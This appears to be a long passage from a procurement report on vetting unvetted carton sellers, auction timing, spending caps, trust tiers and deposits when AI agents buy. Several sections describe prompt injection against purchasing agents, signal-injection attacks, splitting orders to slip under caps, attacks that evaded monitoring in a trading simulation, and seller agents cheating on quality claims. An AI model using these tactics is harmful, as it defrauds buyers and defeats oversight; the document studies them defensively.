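
Although a seller that quits an ordinary auction has lost, under post-qualification it can still get the contract if the lower bidders fail their checks.

Suppose the manufacturer had one vetted supplier and one entrant with an 80% chance of passing vetting. The supplier's costs are $93 a pallet and its current price is $100. If it drops out at $100, it has a 20% chance of keeping the contract and earning $7 a pallet. If it bids down to $94 and the entrant is still bidding, it has the same 20% chance of keeping the contract but would earn only $1 a pallet. Lowering its bid therefore makes sense only if the entrant is likely to drop out first.

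Wan and colleagues find that a supplier in this position should drop out at once if its costs are high and hope the entrant fails vetting. If its costs are very low, it should stay in until it wins. If they are in between, it should compete for a while and quit before the price reaches its own cost. A high current price makes quitting early more attractive because the supplier has more profit to protect.

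Once the vetted supplier has left the auction, entrants also quit before the price falls to their costs. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, four entrants remain, each with a 50% chance of passing vetting. One has costs of $18,000 and at first plans to quit at $26,640. As its rivals leave, it raises that figure to $32,310 and then to $44,710. It wins when the last rival, whose costs are $36,000, quits at $64,460. In an ordinary auction, that rival would have stayed in until the price fell to $36,000. Starting with many bidders therefore doesn't guarantee a low final price.

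The carton manufacturer has some protection because it has three vetted suppliers. The two papers on descending auctions assume just one, but their reasoning extends easily to three. A vetted supplier that quits while another is still bidding can't win, since the buyer already has a cheaper vetted supplier. The three should therefore compete as hard as they do now until only one is left. Quotes from outsiders shouldn't raise the price the manufacturer pays, and may lower it.

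### When later vetting is cheaper

Zhang and colleagues prove that vetting sellers after they quote (post-qualification) costs the buyer less if checks are expensive enough, if there are enough entrants or if entrants are likely enough to pass. When checks are expensive, the buyer saves more by not vetting sellers that would have lost anyway. Under post-qualification, extra entrants add competition without adding many checks. When nearly everyone passes, a seller gains little by dropping out early in the hope that its rivals fail the check.

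They also compared the two methods in 19,635 simulated scenarios, with checks costing $1,000 to $20,000, pass rates of 15% to 95% and up to 15 entrants. A buyer who picked the cheaper method each time spent 32.67% less on average than one who always vetted first. The saving was about 2% or less in a tenth of the scenarios and above 60% in another tenth. A theoretically ideal procedure would save more, but its payment rules are so complicated that few buyers could explain them to a supplier. Choosing the cheaper of the two simple methods achieved 72% of the ideal procedure's saving on average.

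A carton buyer should expect to save less than a third of its bill. In the simulations, a supplier's cost could be anything from zero to $100,000, so one more bidder might be able to do the job for almost nothing. In the carton example, costs run only from $80 to $120, and adding all five outsiders would cut the bill by 11% even if vetting were free. The average saving in the simulations also can't be negative, because the simulated buyer always knows which method will be cheaper.

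### The carton example

Vetting all five outsiders first costs the manufacturer $7,500. If it vets in order of bid instead, it always pays for one check, needs a second 20% of the time, a third 4% of the time, and so on:

$1,500 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + 0.0016) ≈ $1,875

The manufacturer saves $5,625 on checks, which is about $2.80 a pallet. Later vetting therefore wins unless it raises bids by more than that.

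The bidding rules from Zhang and colleagues make it possible to estimate the rise. The table assumes the worst case for the buyer, in which the last vetted supplier drops out as soon as the other two have. Its figures, like all those for this buyer, are illustrative.

| Method | Price per pallet | Checks | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of three | $100.00 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Vet all five outsiders, then take bids | $90.14 | $7,500 | $187,800 |
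| Take bids, then vet from the cheapest | $92.81 | $1,550 | $187,200 |

Bids rise by about $2.70 a pallet, which cancels nearly all the saving on checks. The checks cost less than $1,875 because a vetted supplier sometimes bids so low that no outsider is worth checking. Both methods save the manufacturer more than $12,000 a year compared with the allowlist, so letting outsiders compete matters far more than when they are vetted. The timing matters more if vetting is expensive. At $3,000 a check, later vetting would save about $6,000 a year more than pre-qualification, even if the manufacturer pre-qualified only three outsiders to limit the expense.

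The estimate assumes that cheap sellers are as likely to pass as expensive ones. If weak carton makers tend to quote lowest, the manufacturer will have to check more sellers before one passes. At a 50% pass rate, it would need almost two checks on average, costing about $2,900.

It also assumes one contract for the whole year. If the manufacturer held a separate auction for each of its 50 weekly orders, a different outsider might be cheapest each time, and it would soon have vetted most of them anyway.

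Post-qualification can also take longer, because the checks run one after another, and one time in five the first seller fails and the manufacturer has to start again. Under pre-qualification, all the checks run together and take six weeks. To reduce the risk of delay, the manufacturer could vet the two cheapest outsiders at once for $3,000, which gives a 96% chance that at least one passes. It should also ask for quotes that stay valid for three months or are tied to a published index of paper prices, so that a carton maker doesn't withdraw its offer during the checks.

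Seeing the price first could affect the vetting. A manager who knows a seller is $8 cheaper may be tempted to overlook accounts that were filed late. The manufacturer should decide what counts as a pass before anyone opens the quotes.

### What people did in the laboratory

Wan and colleagues tested their theory on 131 people, mostly undergraduates, who earned cash based on their performance. Some played the vetted supplier and bid against a programmed entrant, while others played the buyer and chose when to vet.

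The suppliers held back, but less than they should have. When checks were cheap and the entrant had a 70% chance of passing, the best strategy was to drop out immediately about 70% of the time, but they did so only 22% of the time. The average contract price was 84.17 in the experiment's currency, compared with a predicted 94.94.

This eagerness changed which method was better for the buyer. The next table shows the buyer's average total cost in the same setting.

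| Who played the vetted supplier | Vetting first | Vetting later |
|---|---|---|
| A computer using the best strategy | 85.84 | 92.69 |
| A person | 87.43 | 82.93 |

Buyers facing the computer learned to vet first. Those facing people moved towards vetting later, although the difference in cost was only weakly significant.

A carton maker's AI agent may bid more like the computer. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with people in several kinds of auction. In second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, people tended to bid too much, while most models that strayed from the best strategy bid too little. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model of the five, followed the best strategy almost exactly when each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. None of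 these auctions involved vetting, so the evidence is indirect. But if sellers increasingly use agents like GPT-5-mini, the manufacturer shouldn't count on them to bid too low by mistake.

Simulating more than 5,000 bidders cost Shah and colleagues less than $400, so the manufacturer could try out its auction rules on simulated carton makers first. Shah and colleagues recommend such simulations for comparing auction rules but warn against using them to predict how large people's errors will be.

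### What changes when an agent collects the quotes

Asking 40 carton makers for quotes costs an agent little more than asking five. In the model, the case for vetting later gets stronger as more sellers enter, but this assumes that every entrant has the same chance of passing. If 35 of the 40 are frauds and all quote below the honest sellers, the manufacturer could spend $52,500 vetting them before it reaches an honest seller.

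A cheap first round of checks would prevent most of that. Suppose an automatic search of company registers and bank details costs $20 a seller and catches 30 of the 35 frauds. Searching all 40 sellers costs $800, and the manufacturer then wastes at most $7,500 on full checks of the five remaining frauds.

Vetting sellers after they quote doesn't help with urgent orders. If the manufacturer needs 40 pallets by Friday, an outsider that charges $6 less per pallet would save it $240, which wouldn't justify a $1,500 check even if the check could finish in time. The agent should place such orders with vetted suppliers and invite outsiders to bid for contracts that start in a few months.

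Sellers also get tired of quoting without winning. Suppose an outsider spends half an hour, worth $30, on each quote and makes $6 a pallet when it wins. It has a one-in-eight chance of being cheapest and, if it is, an 80% chance of passing vetting. On a weekly order of 40 pallets, a quote brings in $24 on average, so the seller loses money by replying. On a contract for the whole year, the same quote is worth $1,200. Sellers with their own agents can spend less on each quote, but the manufacturer will still get better answers if it requests quotes only for large orders.

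The manufacturer may also be tempted to show an outsider's low quote to its existing supplier, get a discount and never vet the outsider. This saves $1,500 once, but outsiders then learn that their low quotes only help a rival keep its customer, and they stop sending them. The payment rule that Wan and colleagues analyse requires the buyer to refuse new offers once the auction is over.

### Taking quotes in a fixed form

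The agent reads every quote from an unknown seller, and the tests on older models showed that fake instructions in a seller's description can divert payments. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by limiting what sellers can send.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) divides the work between two models. The first reads the untrusted text but can't act. It passes on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. The second model decides what to do and never sees the original text, so a hidden instruction can't reach it.

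They tested this on a shopping agent that used GPT-4o. Each attack hid a false warning in a customer review, telling the agent that the product was illegal and that it should go back and buy something else. The attack worked on the ordinary agent for 31.7% of the products that agent would otherwise have chosen, and it never worked on the divided agent. The divided agent also shopped just as well, completing 22.4% of requests compared with 21.8% for the ordinary agent, though both rates are low.

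The restriction does more harm when a task depends on details. On a software repair task, the same method reduced GPT-5.2's success rate from 68.3% to 45%, because the agent could no longer read the full description of the bug. A carton quote loses much less, since most of it fits into a price per pallet, a freight charge, a delivery time and a grade of cardboard. If sellers type these into a web form, the manufacturer doesn't need the first model. For unusual products, such as a padded insert that nobody else makes, the form could have a comments box that only a person reads.

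A fixed form doesn't stop a seller from lying. A carton maker can enter a strength that its boxes don't have, and Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a purchasing system for industrial parts that sensibly treats any claim without proper evidence as "unknown" and won't add the product to its list of valid options because of that claim. The manufacturer could rank a quote by price while the box strength is still unknown, but refuse to order until somebody has tested the boxes.

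Accurate figures can still mislead an AI agent. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) describes attacks on AI pricing agents that work without giving them instructions. The attacker reformats the figures, reorders them or adds a comment. Choosing the cheapest quote doesn't require a language model, so ordinary software can rank the quotes instead, and it can deal with much of this by first putting every figure in the same format.

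The manufacturer should also keep the permission to collect quotes separate from the permission to pay. If its payment software still accepts only vetted sellers, an unvetted seller that fools the agent can cost the manufacturer a $1,500 vetting check, but can't collect $4,000 for a week's cartons that never arrive.

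## Setting spending caps and trust tiers for unvetted sellers

A full check of a carton maker costs the manufacturer $1,500 and takes six weeks. The manufacturer can skip most of this check for small orders if it limits how much money an unvetted seller can take. To set the limits, it has to estimate how often unvetted sellers fail, what a failure costs and what a seller could gain by cheating.

### The break-even failure rate

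Suppose a manufacturer needs 40 pallets of cartons for the week. Its vetted suppliers charge $100 a pallet, and an unvetted carton maker offers them at $90, paid in advance. The manufacturer saves $400 if the cartons arrive. If they never arrive, it loses its $3,600 payment and another $3,400 in rush freight and missed shipments, a total of $7,000.

Write s for the saving, L for the loss and p for the chance that the seller fails. The order pays on average if:

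(1 − p) × s > p × L, which means p < s/(s + L)

The break-even failure rate here is 400/7,400, or 5.4%. The manufacturer should accept if it expects fewer than about one in 18 such orders to fail. This rate depends heavily on the order's terms.

| Order | Saving | Loss if it fails | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pallets at $90, paid in advance | $400 | $7,000 | 5.4% |
| 40 pallets at $90, paid on delivery | $400 | $3,400 | 10.5% |
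| 40 pallets at $96, paid in advance | $160 | $7,240 | 2.2% |
| 5 pallets at $90, paid in advance | $50 | $450 | 10.0% |

In the last row, the manufacturer has enough stock to do without five pallets, so it can lose only its payment. The break-even rate then equals the discount, so a seller that is 10% cheaper is worth the risk if it fails less than 10% of the time.

A seller can also partly fail, by sending weak boxes or adding charges, much as newly admitted military contractors ran over budget. The manufacturer should subtract the average cost of these problems from s before using the formula.

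### What official fraud figures show

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts cases in which a customer was tricked into sending a bank transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The averages below are total losses divided by the number of cases or complaints.

| Fraud in 2025 | Cases | Losses | Average |
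|---|---|---|---|
| UK business accounts, goods or services never received | 4,178 | £11.3 million | £2,700 |
| UK business accounts, invoice and mandate scams | 1,217 | £28.0 million | £23,000 |
| US, non-payment or non-delivery | 56,478 | $503 million | $8,900 |
| US, business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

British businesses lost about two and a half times as much to invoice scams, such as fake requests to change a supplier's bank details, as to sellers that never delivered. An allowlist alone doesn't stop these scams, because the scammer poses as a supplier already on the list. A manufacturer that blocks unknown sellers but pays any new account number emailed in a supplier's name is still exposed to the larger loss.

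The manufacturer needs a failure rate per purchase to compare with 5.4%, and none of these figures is one. The Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026) has a headline figure of 76%, but that is the share of US organisations that experienced attempted or actual payments fraud. It counts a firm that blocked one fake invoice among 10,000 payments the same as a firm that lost a million dollars.

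The UK's 4,178 cases amount to one for every 1,360 of its 5.7 million private businesses. If each business prepaid one new seller a year, and banks heard about only one fraud in ten, the failure rate would be very roughly 0.7%. That is well below 5.4%, but these businesses mostly check sellers before paying them. The estimate also leaves out card payments, bankruptcies and bad boxes.

Victims get some of the money back, which lowers L. British businesses recovered 59% of what they lost to sellers that never delivered and 38% of what they lost to invoice scams. If the manufacturer could recover 59% of its $3,600, the break-even rate would rise from 5.4% to 7.6%. A larger firm can't count on recovering this much, because Britain's mandatory reimbursement rules cover only consumers, charities and very small businesses.

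### Why an average failure rate misleads

Criminals change their methods when one stops working. In 2025, UK business accounts had 28% more cases of undelivered goods than the year before and 7% fewer invoice scams. Losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell by 56%. UK Finance credits prevention and customer education for the declines. But in the US, complaints about business email compromise rose from 21,442 to 24,768, according to *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a summary by the law firm Adams and Reese. A rate from one year or country may not apply to another. If fraudsters learn that the manufacturer's agent now pays strangers, next month's sellers will be worse than last month's.

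An agent that picks the cheapest offer will also tend to pick riskier sellers than average. If 2% of carton makers are frauds and the agent receives quotes from 40 carton makers, there is a 55% chance that at least one quote is fraudulent. A fraudulent quote will probably be the cheapest, so the failure rate on the orders the agent places could be closer to 55% than to 2%.

Agents can also repeat a mistake quickly. A clerk who has prepaid an unfamiliar seller will usually wait for the delivery before ordering more. An agent that orders whenever stock runs low could pay the same fraudulent seller several times in the two weeks before the first delivery is due. A fake offer that works on an agent once will probably work on it again, and on other firms' agents that use the same model.

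### How large the caps should be

The most useful cap applies to money outstanding, meaning money that the manufacturer has paid a seller without yet receiving the goods.

A real carton maker with a steady customer has something to lose by cheating. The unvetted maker that charges $96 a pallet and has costs of $90 earns $60 a month if the manufacturer buys ten pallets a month. If there is a 90% chance each month that the orders continue, its expected future profit is:

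$60 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $60 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $540

The carton maker would gain by keeping a $4,000 prepayment and disappearing, but it does better by delivering if the manufacturer has prepaid less than $540. The formula is slightly cautious, since a seller that cheats saves only the cost of making the cartons. A $500 cap would let the manufacturer prepay for five pallets at a time, or about ten a month if each order takes two weeks to arrive.

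The amount a manufacturer can safely pay a seller in advance depends heavily on the chance that orders continue. It is $1,140 when that chance is 95% and $60 when it is 50%. A manufacturer that is about to drop a seller should stop paying it in advance. One large order doesn't justify a higher cap, because it adds nothing to what the seller will earn later.

This reasoning fails for a fraudster who has no cartons and expects no future profit. The cap then only limits the loss per seller, and one fraudster can open many shops. Forty fake sellers at $500 each could take $20,000, so the manufacturer needs a second cap on the total money outstanding with all its unvetted sellers.

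The manufacturer knows of five outside sellers, who could use at most $2,500 at $500 each, so a higher total cap would help only fake sellers. If all five charge $96 a pallet and each delivers five pallets every two weeks, the manufacturer buys 650 pallets a year from them and saves $2,600. Frauds that emptied the $2,500 cap once a year would take nearly all of that. Doubling both the number of sellers and the cap would double the saving and the possible loss, so the arrangement would still save money only if frauds emptied the cap less than about once a year. If deliveries took one week instead of two, the manufacturer could buy twice as many pallets under the same cap and save $5,200 a year.

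A limit on spending per fortnight would be weaker, because it resets whether or not the cartons arrive. Fraudulent sellers could take up to $2,500 every fortnight, or $65,000 a year. A cap on money outstanding frees up only when somebody records a delivery. Staff at the manufacturer's loading dock should make that record, since a fraudulent seller can fake a tracking message. After a missed delivery, the software should also stop all payments to unvetted sellers until a person has found out what happened.

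### Getting around a cap

The simplest way around a $500 limit is to place four orders of $480. An agent may do this without dishonest intent, because someone told it to buy 20 pallets and the software rejected a single order for all of them. People also split orders, even where the rules forbid it. US government staff may not split a purchase to stay under a limit, but Jackson Kelly's *Short Take*, a law firm's summary of an audit at the General Services Administration, reports that split transactions remain a problem there.

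Faquir and Werle (2025), in *Agentic Commerce*, warn that agents could split transactions across platforms and countries to hide where money came from. They are writing about money laundering, but fake sellers could spread sales across many shops in the same way. Faquir and Werle add that traditional warning signs, such as sudden activity in an account, may not help if agents imitate ordinary customers.

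A more patient fraudster delivers small orders as promised and waits for a large one. Romance scammers already build trust by starting with small amounts, which is why their victims make 9.7 payments on average. Purchase scams on UK business accounts average only about 1.6 payments, so few fake sellers may use this method at present. But that average includes only payments that banks identified as fraudulent, so it would miss earlier payments for orders the seller did deliver.

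Patience can even be profitable. A carton maker that delivers ten orders of five pallets earns $300 while it builds its record.

| Method | What the records show | Rule that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting one purchase | Several orders just under the limit for the same goods within a few days | Add up all money outstanding with the seller |
| Running several shops | Different names with the same bank account, phone number or owner | Add up orders by owner and bank account |
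| Waiting for a large order | Perfect small deliveries, then a much larger quote, a discount for paying quickly or new bank details | Limit each order to twice the largest one delivered |

### A set of tiers

Tiered trust means that a seller can do more business as it passes more checks or builds a record. The manufacturer's tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Most money outstanding | How a seller gets in | What moves it down a tier |
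|---|---|---|---|
| Quote only | $0 | Fills in the quote form | Nothing |
| Trial | $500 per seller, $2,500 in all | Passes sanctions screening and a $20 search of registers and bank details | A missed delivery |
| Limited | $2,500 per seller, $5,000 in all | Delivers ten orders in full over at least four months, and its boxes pass a strength test | A delivery more than five days late, or six months without an order |
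| Vetted | $4,000 or more | Passes the full $1,500 check | A check more than a year old |

The limited tier uses the same formula as the trial tier. A seller that supplies 50 pallets a month earns $300 a month, so its expected future profit is $2,700, and a cap of $2,500 is just below that amount.

Some rules have to apply in every tier. The agent can't pay a firm under sanctions, however small the order. Any change of bank details should stop payments until a person has confirmed it by phone. Software can demote a seller immediately, but a person should approve each promotion, because a patient fraudster will aim to be promoted.

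The trial tier makes small purchases worthwhile. A seller that delivers five pallets every two weeks saves the manufacturer $520 a year. Those savings would take almost three years to repay a $1,500 check but only two weeks to repay a $20 search. The trial tier also gives a new carton maker its first sale.

Ten clean deliveries are weak evidence that a seller is reliable. If a seller fails with probability p on each order, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A seller that fails one time in five would still complete ten orders in a row 11% of the time, so the limited tier needs its own spending cap.

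A seller that fails on 1% of orders has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 orders without a failure, so after 300 clean orders the manufacturer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. A seller that is 4% cheaper breaks even at a 4% failure rate. Ruling out a higher rate with the same confidence takes 74 clean orders, or nearly three years at one order a fortnight.

These calculations assume that each future order carries the same risk as the past ones. That is reasonable for late lorries and faulty machines, but false for a seller that fills 300 orders perfectly and plans to keep the payment for order 301 without delivering. Adding up results from many sellers has the same weakness, because 300 clean first orders come from sellers who joined before fraudsters had heard of the trial tier.

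### Thresholds already in use

The US government lets employees with a purchase card make small purchases without seeking competing quotes. The limit for these micro-purchases rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). Sellers normally have to join SAM, the government's supplier register, before making an offer, but the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.1102 Policy* (2026) exempts micro-purchases that an employee both makes and pays for with the card.

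The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined the system when the limit was $3,500 for most purchases. In fiscal year 2014, agencies made over 17 million micro-purchases worth $8.7 billion, or about $500 each. For *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), GAO tested 300 of them chosen at random and searched certain categories for suspicious ones. It estimated that 22% lacked complete records of approval, but found little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent purchases.

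FEDweek's *IG Council Calls for Tighter Controls Over Purchase Cards* reports that inspectors from 20 agencies later reviewed about 1,200 of the riskiest purchases from 1.8 million made over six months. They found that 501 broke the rules but saw no evidence of fraud.

The cards also saved a lot of paperwork. A 1994 study by several agencies, cited in GAO's *Acquisition Reform*, found that the cards had often cut the cost of making a purchase by more than half.

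This is encouraging for the manufacturer's trial tier, but the audits focused on whether staff misused their cards, so they don't show how often sellers failed to deliver. The low limit also didn't work without supervision. GAO's earlier *Government Purchase Cards* (2002) describes agencies where weak review and monitoring let cardholders make fraudulent and abusive purchases.

The Department of the Interior refused GAO's request to document approvals for every small purchase, arguing that the work would cost more than it saved. GAO replied that the department could approve broad categories in advance. The cost matters much less for an agent, since software can, almost for free, record the request, the competing quotes and the rule that allowed each payment.

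Banks and payment companies also use thresholds. In India, a person without full identity documents can open a small account that holds up to 50,000 rupees and receives up to 100,000 a year. Companies such as Stripe and Square let a small shop start accepting cards after a short check, then ask for more information as its sales grow. They can take this risk partly because they handle the shop's money and can hold it back if something looks wrong. The manufacturer can't do that once it has prepaid a stranger.

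The INFORM Consumers Act, a US law in force since June 2023, makes online marketplaces verify the bank details, tax number and contact details of sellers with at least 200 sales of new consumer goods and $5,000 in revenue within a year. A seller must reach both figures, so the law doesn't cover somebody who sells 50 non-existent laptops at $1,000 each. The manufacturer should set its own limits in dollars, since a fraudster can take a lot of money in a few large sales. In Britain, the banks' trade body, UK Finance, has asked the government to make marketplaces verify sellers by law.

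### What agent payment systems can enforce

A scoped payment token can enforce the $500 limit on a single payment, but it can't limit the total across several tokens. An agent could issue ten $500 tokens to the same carton maker, and each would be valid. The deployer needs a separate program that adds up the money outstanding and blocks any new token that would exceed either cap.

ACI Worldwide describes today's mandates as fairly simple, covering spending caps, approved merchants and time windows, and expects more complex conditions later. A rule such as "allow $2,500 after ten deliveries" therefore has to run in the deployer's own software for now. The deployer should also be able to cancel an agent's authority immediately, because an agent can complete several purchases before anyone notices a problem.

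Other systems are meant to create a public record of each agent. ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for registries on the Ethereum blockchain that hold agents' identities, feedback from those who dealt with them and the results of outside checks. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) treats such registries as one part of a wider system that also needs authorisation, payment controls and someone who stays accountable. Gong argues that the aim should be to increase what people can safely delegate, which is also the purpose of a trial tier.

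A registry could show the manufacturer how a seller's agent has treated other buyers. But Gong points out that software can already trade on a blockchain without the account opening and identity checks of ordinary finance. A fraudster could create 40 identities and have them praise one another. The manufacturer should count feedback only from buyers it recognises, and keep its total cap however good a new seller's ratings are.

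*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) applies tiers to the agent that does the trading. At the lowest of five levels, the agent can do only approved small tasks. Higher levels let it accept contracts, make its own deals, hire other agents and finally modify itself, with a larger budget at each step. Three tests measure whether the agent follows constraints, resists invented facts and changes its behaviour in response to a good ethical objection, and the lowest score sets its level.

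An agent's scores fall as time passes since its last test:

current score = test score × e^(−λt)

With a test score of 0.8, a pass mark of 0.6 and a decay rate λ of 0.1 a month, the agent loses its level after about three months unless it passes again. Random inspections can demote it sooner, and any change to the model cancels its approval. The manufacturer could apply similar rules to sellers. A carton maker that delivered well two years ago may have new owners, so its old record should count for less. A seller with an excellent delivery record but unconfirmed bank details should stay in the lowest tier.

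Baxi's system is a theoretical proposal, and one of its main proofs doesn't work. Baxi claims that overall safety, measured as an average score weighted by how much money each agent has at stake, can't fall as new agents join. But if one agent scores 0.9 and another joins with the same amount at stake and a score of 0.6, the average falls to 0.75. The limit on each agent's losses does hold, but only because the system forbids agents from taking on more than their budgets allow, and someone still has to choose those budgets.

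### Measuring what a control prevents and what it costs

A manufacturer that sees no fraud after introducing a cap can't tell whether the cap prevented fraud or no one attempted it, or whether the cap also blocked honest sellers. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate these possibilities. They built a simulated financial market and tested controls on AI trading agents in November 2026. They measured how often a rule raised an alert, how much an attacker could still gain, and how much legitimate business the control blocked.

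Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 traded in 1,680 sessions, each equivalent to 12 minutes of trading. In some sessions the agent had to buy a fixed quantity cheaply, and in others to offer to buy and sell at the same time. Some sessions had controls that could reject an order before it reached the market.

The only alerts came from agents that accidentally traded with themselves. Without controls or a reminder about proper conduct, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions. With the controls, the number was bound to fall to zero because the software rejected every such order. The manufacturer could be misled by a similar figure. If its payment software blocks anything above $500, a monthly report of payments above $500 will always show zero, even if the company is losing $480 at a time to fraud.

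The controls also reduced the amount Sonnet both bought and sold by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit on the number of different prices it could offer, 16 broke the rule against trading with itself, and nine broke the cap on total open orders. Most of the reduction therefore came from a rule unrelated to the problem that occurred. If the manufacturer records which rule blocked each purchase, it can find and loosen a rule like that without changing the others.

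A one-sentence reminder about proper conduct reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of trade. Haiku had almost no alerts to begin with, and the reminder only made it trade less. A deployer that changes models should therefore test its instructions again.

Nandi and colleagues also tested attacks that their agents had not attempted. One attack split a 60-unit order, which would have broken the size limit, into six orders of ten. The rules that checked each order separately missed it in all 40 trials, but a rule that added the orders together caught it every time. The team then used a search program to look for better attacks. Under one assumption about how prices react, it found a method that kept about 81% of the original attacker's gain and raised no alerts in 100 new trials.

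Tighter caps reduced what this kind of attacker could gain, but they also hurt honest traders. The looser of two caps on total open orders cut the gain from 9.78 to 6.14 in the simulation's units, and a cap half that size cut it to 3.32. In a related test, the tighter cap shut large legitimate traders out of the market almost completely. A detector trained on similar attacks caught all 2,400 test cases but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large trader. These numbers depend on how strongly prices react to visible orders. Prices don't react that way when a firm buys cartons, so the method applies to such purchases better than the results do.

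The manufacturer could replay a year of orders with its five outsiders and 40 invented frauds, some of which split their sales or wait for a large order. It should run the same replay with each set of caps. The results might look like this:

| Caps | Taken by frauds | Saved by buying from honest outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| $500 per seller | $20,000 | $2,600 |
| $500 per seller and $2,500 in total | $2,500 | $1,800 |

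In this example the total cap prevents $17,500 of losses. It also costs $800 in savings, because frauds sometimes use up the cap and the agent has to turn away an honest seller. The manufacturer would still lose $700 in a year with an attack this large, so it should also estimate how likely such an attack is.

A business setting spending caps and trust tiers may need to write the fraudsters' tactics itself. When Nandi and colleagues asked Sonnet to design attacks that would avoid detection, it refused in all 240 rounds and offered to help with detection instead.

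## Deposits, guarantees and human approval

A spending cap limits how much the carton manufacturer can lose to an unvetted seller, but the manufacturer still bears the loss. Other designs make someone else bear it, or let a person stop a bad order.

| Design | Who pays | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller deposit | The seller, if the buyer proves it lied | Lies about quality that a test can expose | Faults nobody can prove, and theft of a prepayment larger than the deposit |
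| Escrow | Whoever pays the fee, and the seller, who waits for its money | Payment for goods that never arrive | Rush freight, and faults found after the money is released |
| Platform guarantee | Usually the seller, or the platform if the seller has vanished | Loss of the purchase price | The buyer's other losses |
| Card protection | Usually the seller, sometimes the card company | Non-delivery and some agent errors | Bank transfers and vague instructions |
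| Insurance | The buyer, through premiums | A loss too big for the buyer to absorb | The fraud itself |
| Human approval | The buyer, in staff time and delay | Orders that look wrong | A fake seller that looks real |

### Deposits that a seller loses for lying

A warrant is a deposit that a seller forfeits if its claim about a good proves false. Because the seller pays in advance, the buyer doesn't have to track it down afterwards. Tracking sellers down may become harder as AI agents start selling. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, which makes it difficult to work out whom to hold responsible.

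*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. Each seller chose whether to make good or poor products and how to advertise them. Buyers could see the advertised quality and the seller's ratings, but learned the true quality only after paying.

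In one version of the market, ratings were the only protection. In the other, a seller could also attach an $8 deposit to a claim of good quality. A buyer who doubted the claim could pay $1 to challenge it, and collected the deposit if it was false. The payoffs made cheating tempting unless the seller expected a challenge:

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product honestly | $4 | $4 |
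| Sells a poor product honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good and gets away with it | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells a poor product as good and loses its deposit | −$2 | $3 |

The next table gives averages per run, over five runs of each version.

| Result | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Products sold | 357 | 462 |
| Poor products sold as good | 46 | 14 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
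| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The share of dishonest sales fell from 13% to 3%. Buyers' gains nearly doubled, and sellers' profits rose by about a third because they made more good products. Ratings alone are a weak deterrent when a seller expects to leave. Every seller in the ratings-only version said it would switch to poor products when asked to imagine that the market was about to close.

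The deposits seem to have worked by deterring cheats, because the reported totals include no penalties. The 14 remaining fakes earned $84 in total, exactly the $6 each that a cheat makes when it keeps its deposit. Some of these sellers may have posted no deposit, since it was optional and buyers bought everything on offer anyway. The manufacturer should therefore require a deposit from every unvetted seller it wants to cover.

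### How large the deposit has to be

An honest seller earns the price minus the cost of good products. A cheat earns the same price minus the lower cost of poor ones, but risks losing its deposit. Cheating stops paying when:

chance of a successful challenge × deposit > cost saved by supplying poor goods

In the simulation, cheating saved $2 but risked an $8 deposit, so honesty paid better if more than a quarter of false claims were successfully challenged.

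Suppose good cartons cost an unvetted maker $90 a pallet and weak ones cost $80. On 40 pallets, cheating saves it $400. The manufacturer can pick orders at random and pay $30 to test the boxes' strength. If the test always catches weak boxes, the deposit has to exceed these amounts:

| Share of orders tested | Deposit must exceed | Average testing cost per order |
|---|---|---|
| All | $400 | $30.00 |
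| Half | $800 | $15.00 |
| A quarter | $1,600 | $7.50 |
| A tenth | $4,000 | $3.00 |

These deposits deter a real carton maker from cutting corners, but not a fraudster who collects a prepayment. A fake seller that posts a $1,600 deposit, collects $3,840 for 40 pallets at $96 each, and disappears gains $2,240. The manufacturer should combine a deposit of this size with payment on delivery.

A deposit large enough to deter cheating may still be too small to compensate the buyer. If weak boxes collapse in transit and ruin $3,000 worth of lamps, an $800 deposit covers about a quarter of the damage.

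### What the simulation leaves out

In TruthMarketTwin, the software had access to each product's true quality, so a challenge against a false claim always succeeded. In practice, a carton maker can argue that its boxes were strong when they left the factory and went soft in the manufacturer's damp warehouse. If the manufacturer gets to keep the deposit, it also has a reason to complain unfairly. The two sides would need to agree in advance on a test and somebody neutral to run it.

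The platform set all the prices, so the experiment can't show whether sellers would charge more to cover the cost of a deposit. The experiment also used a single 2024 model and only five runs per version. Since buyers bought everything, a profit-maximizing seller would have cheated every time in the ratings-only market, yet most sales there were honest. Another model could start out much more or much less honest.

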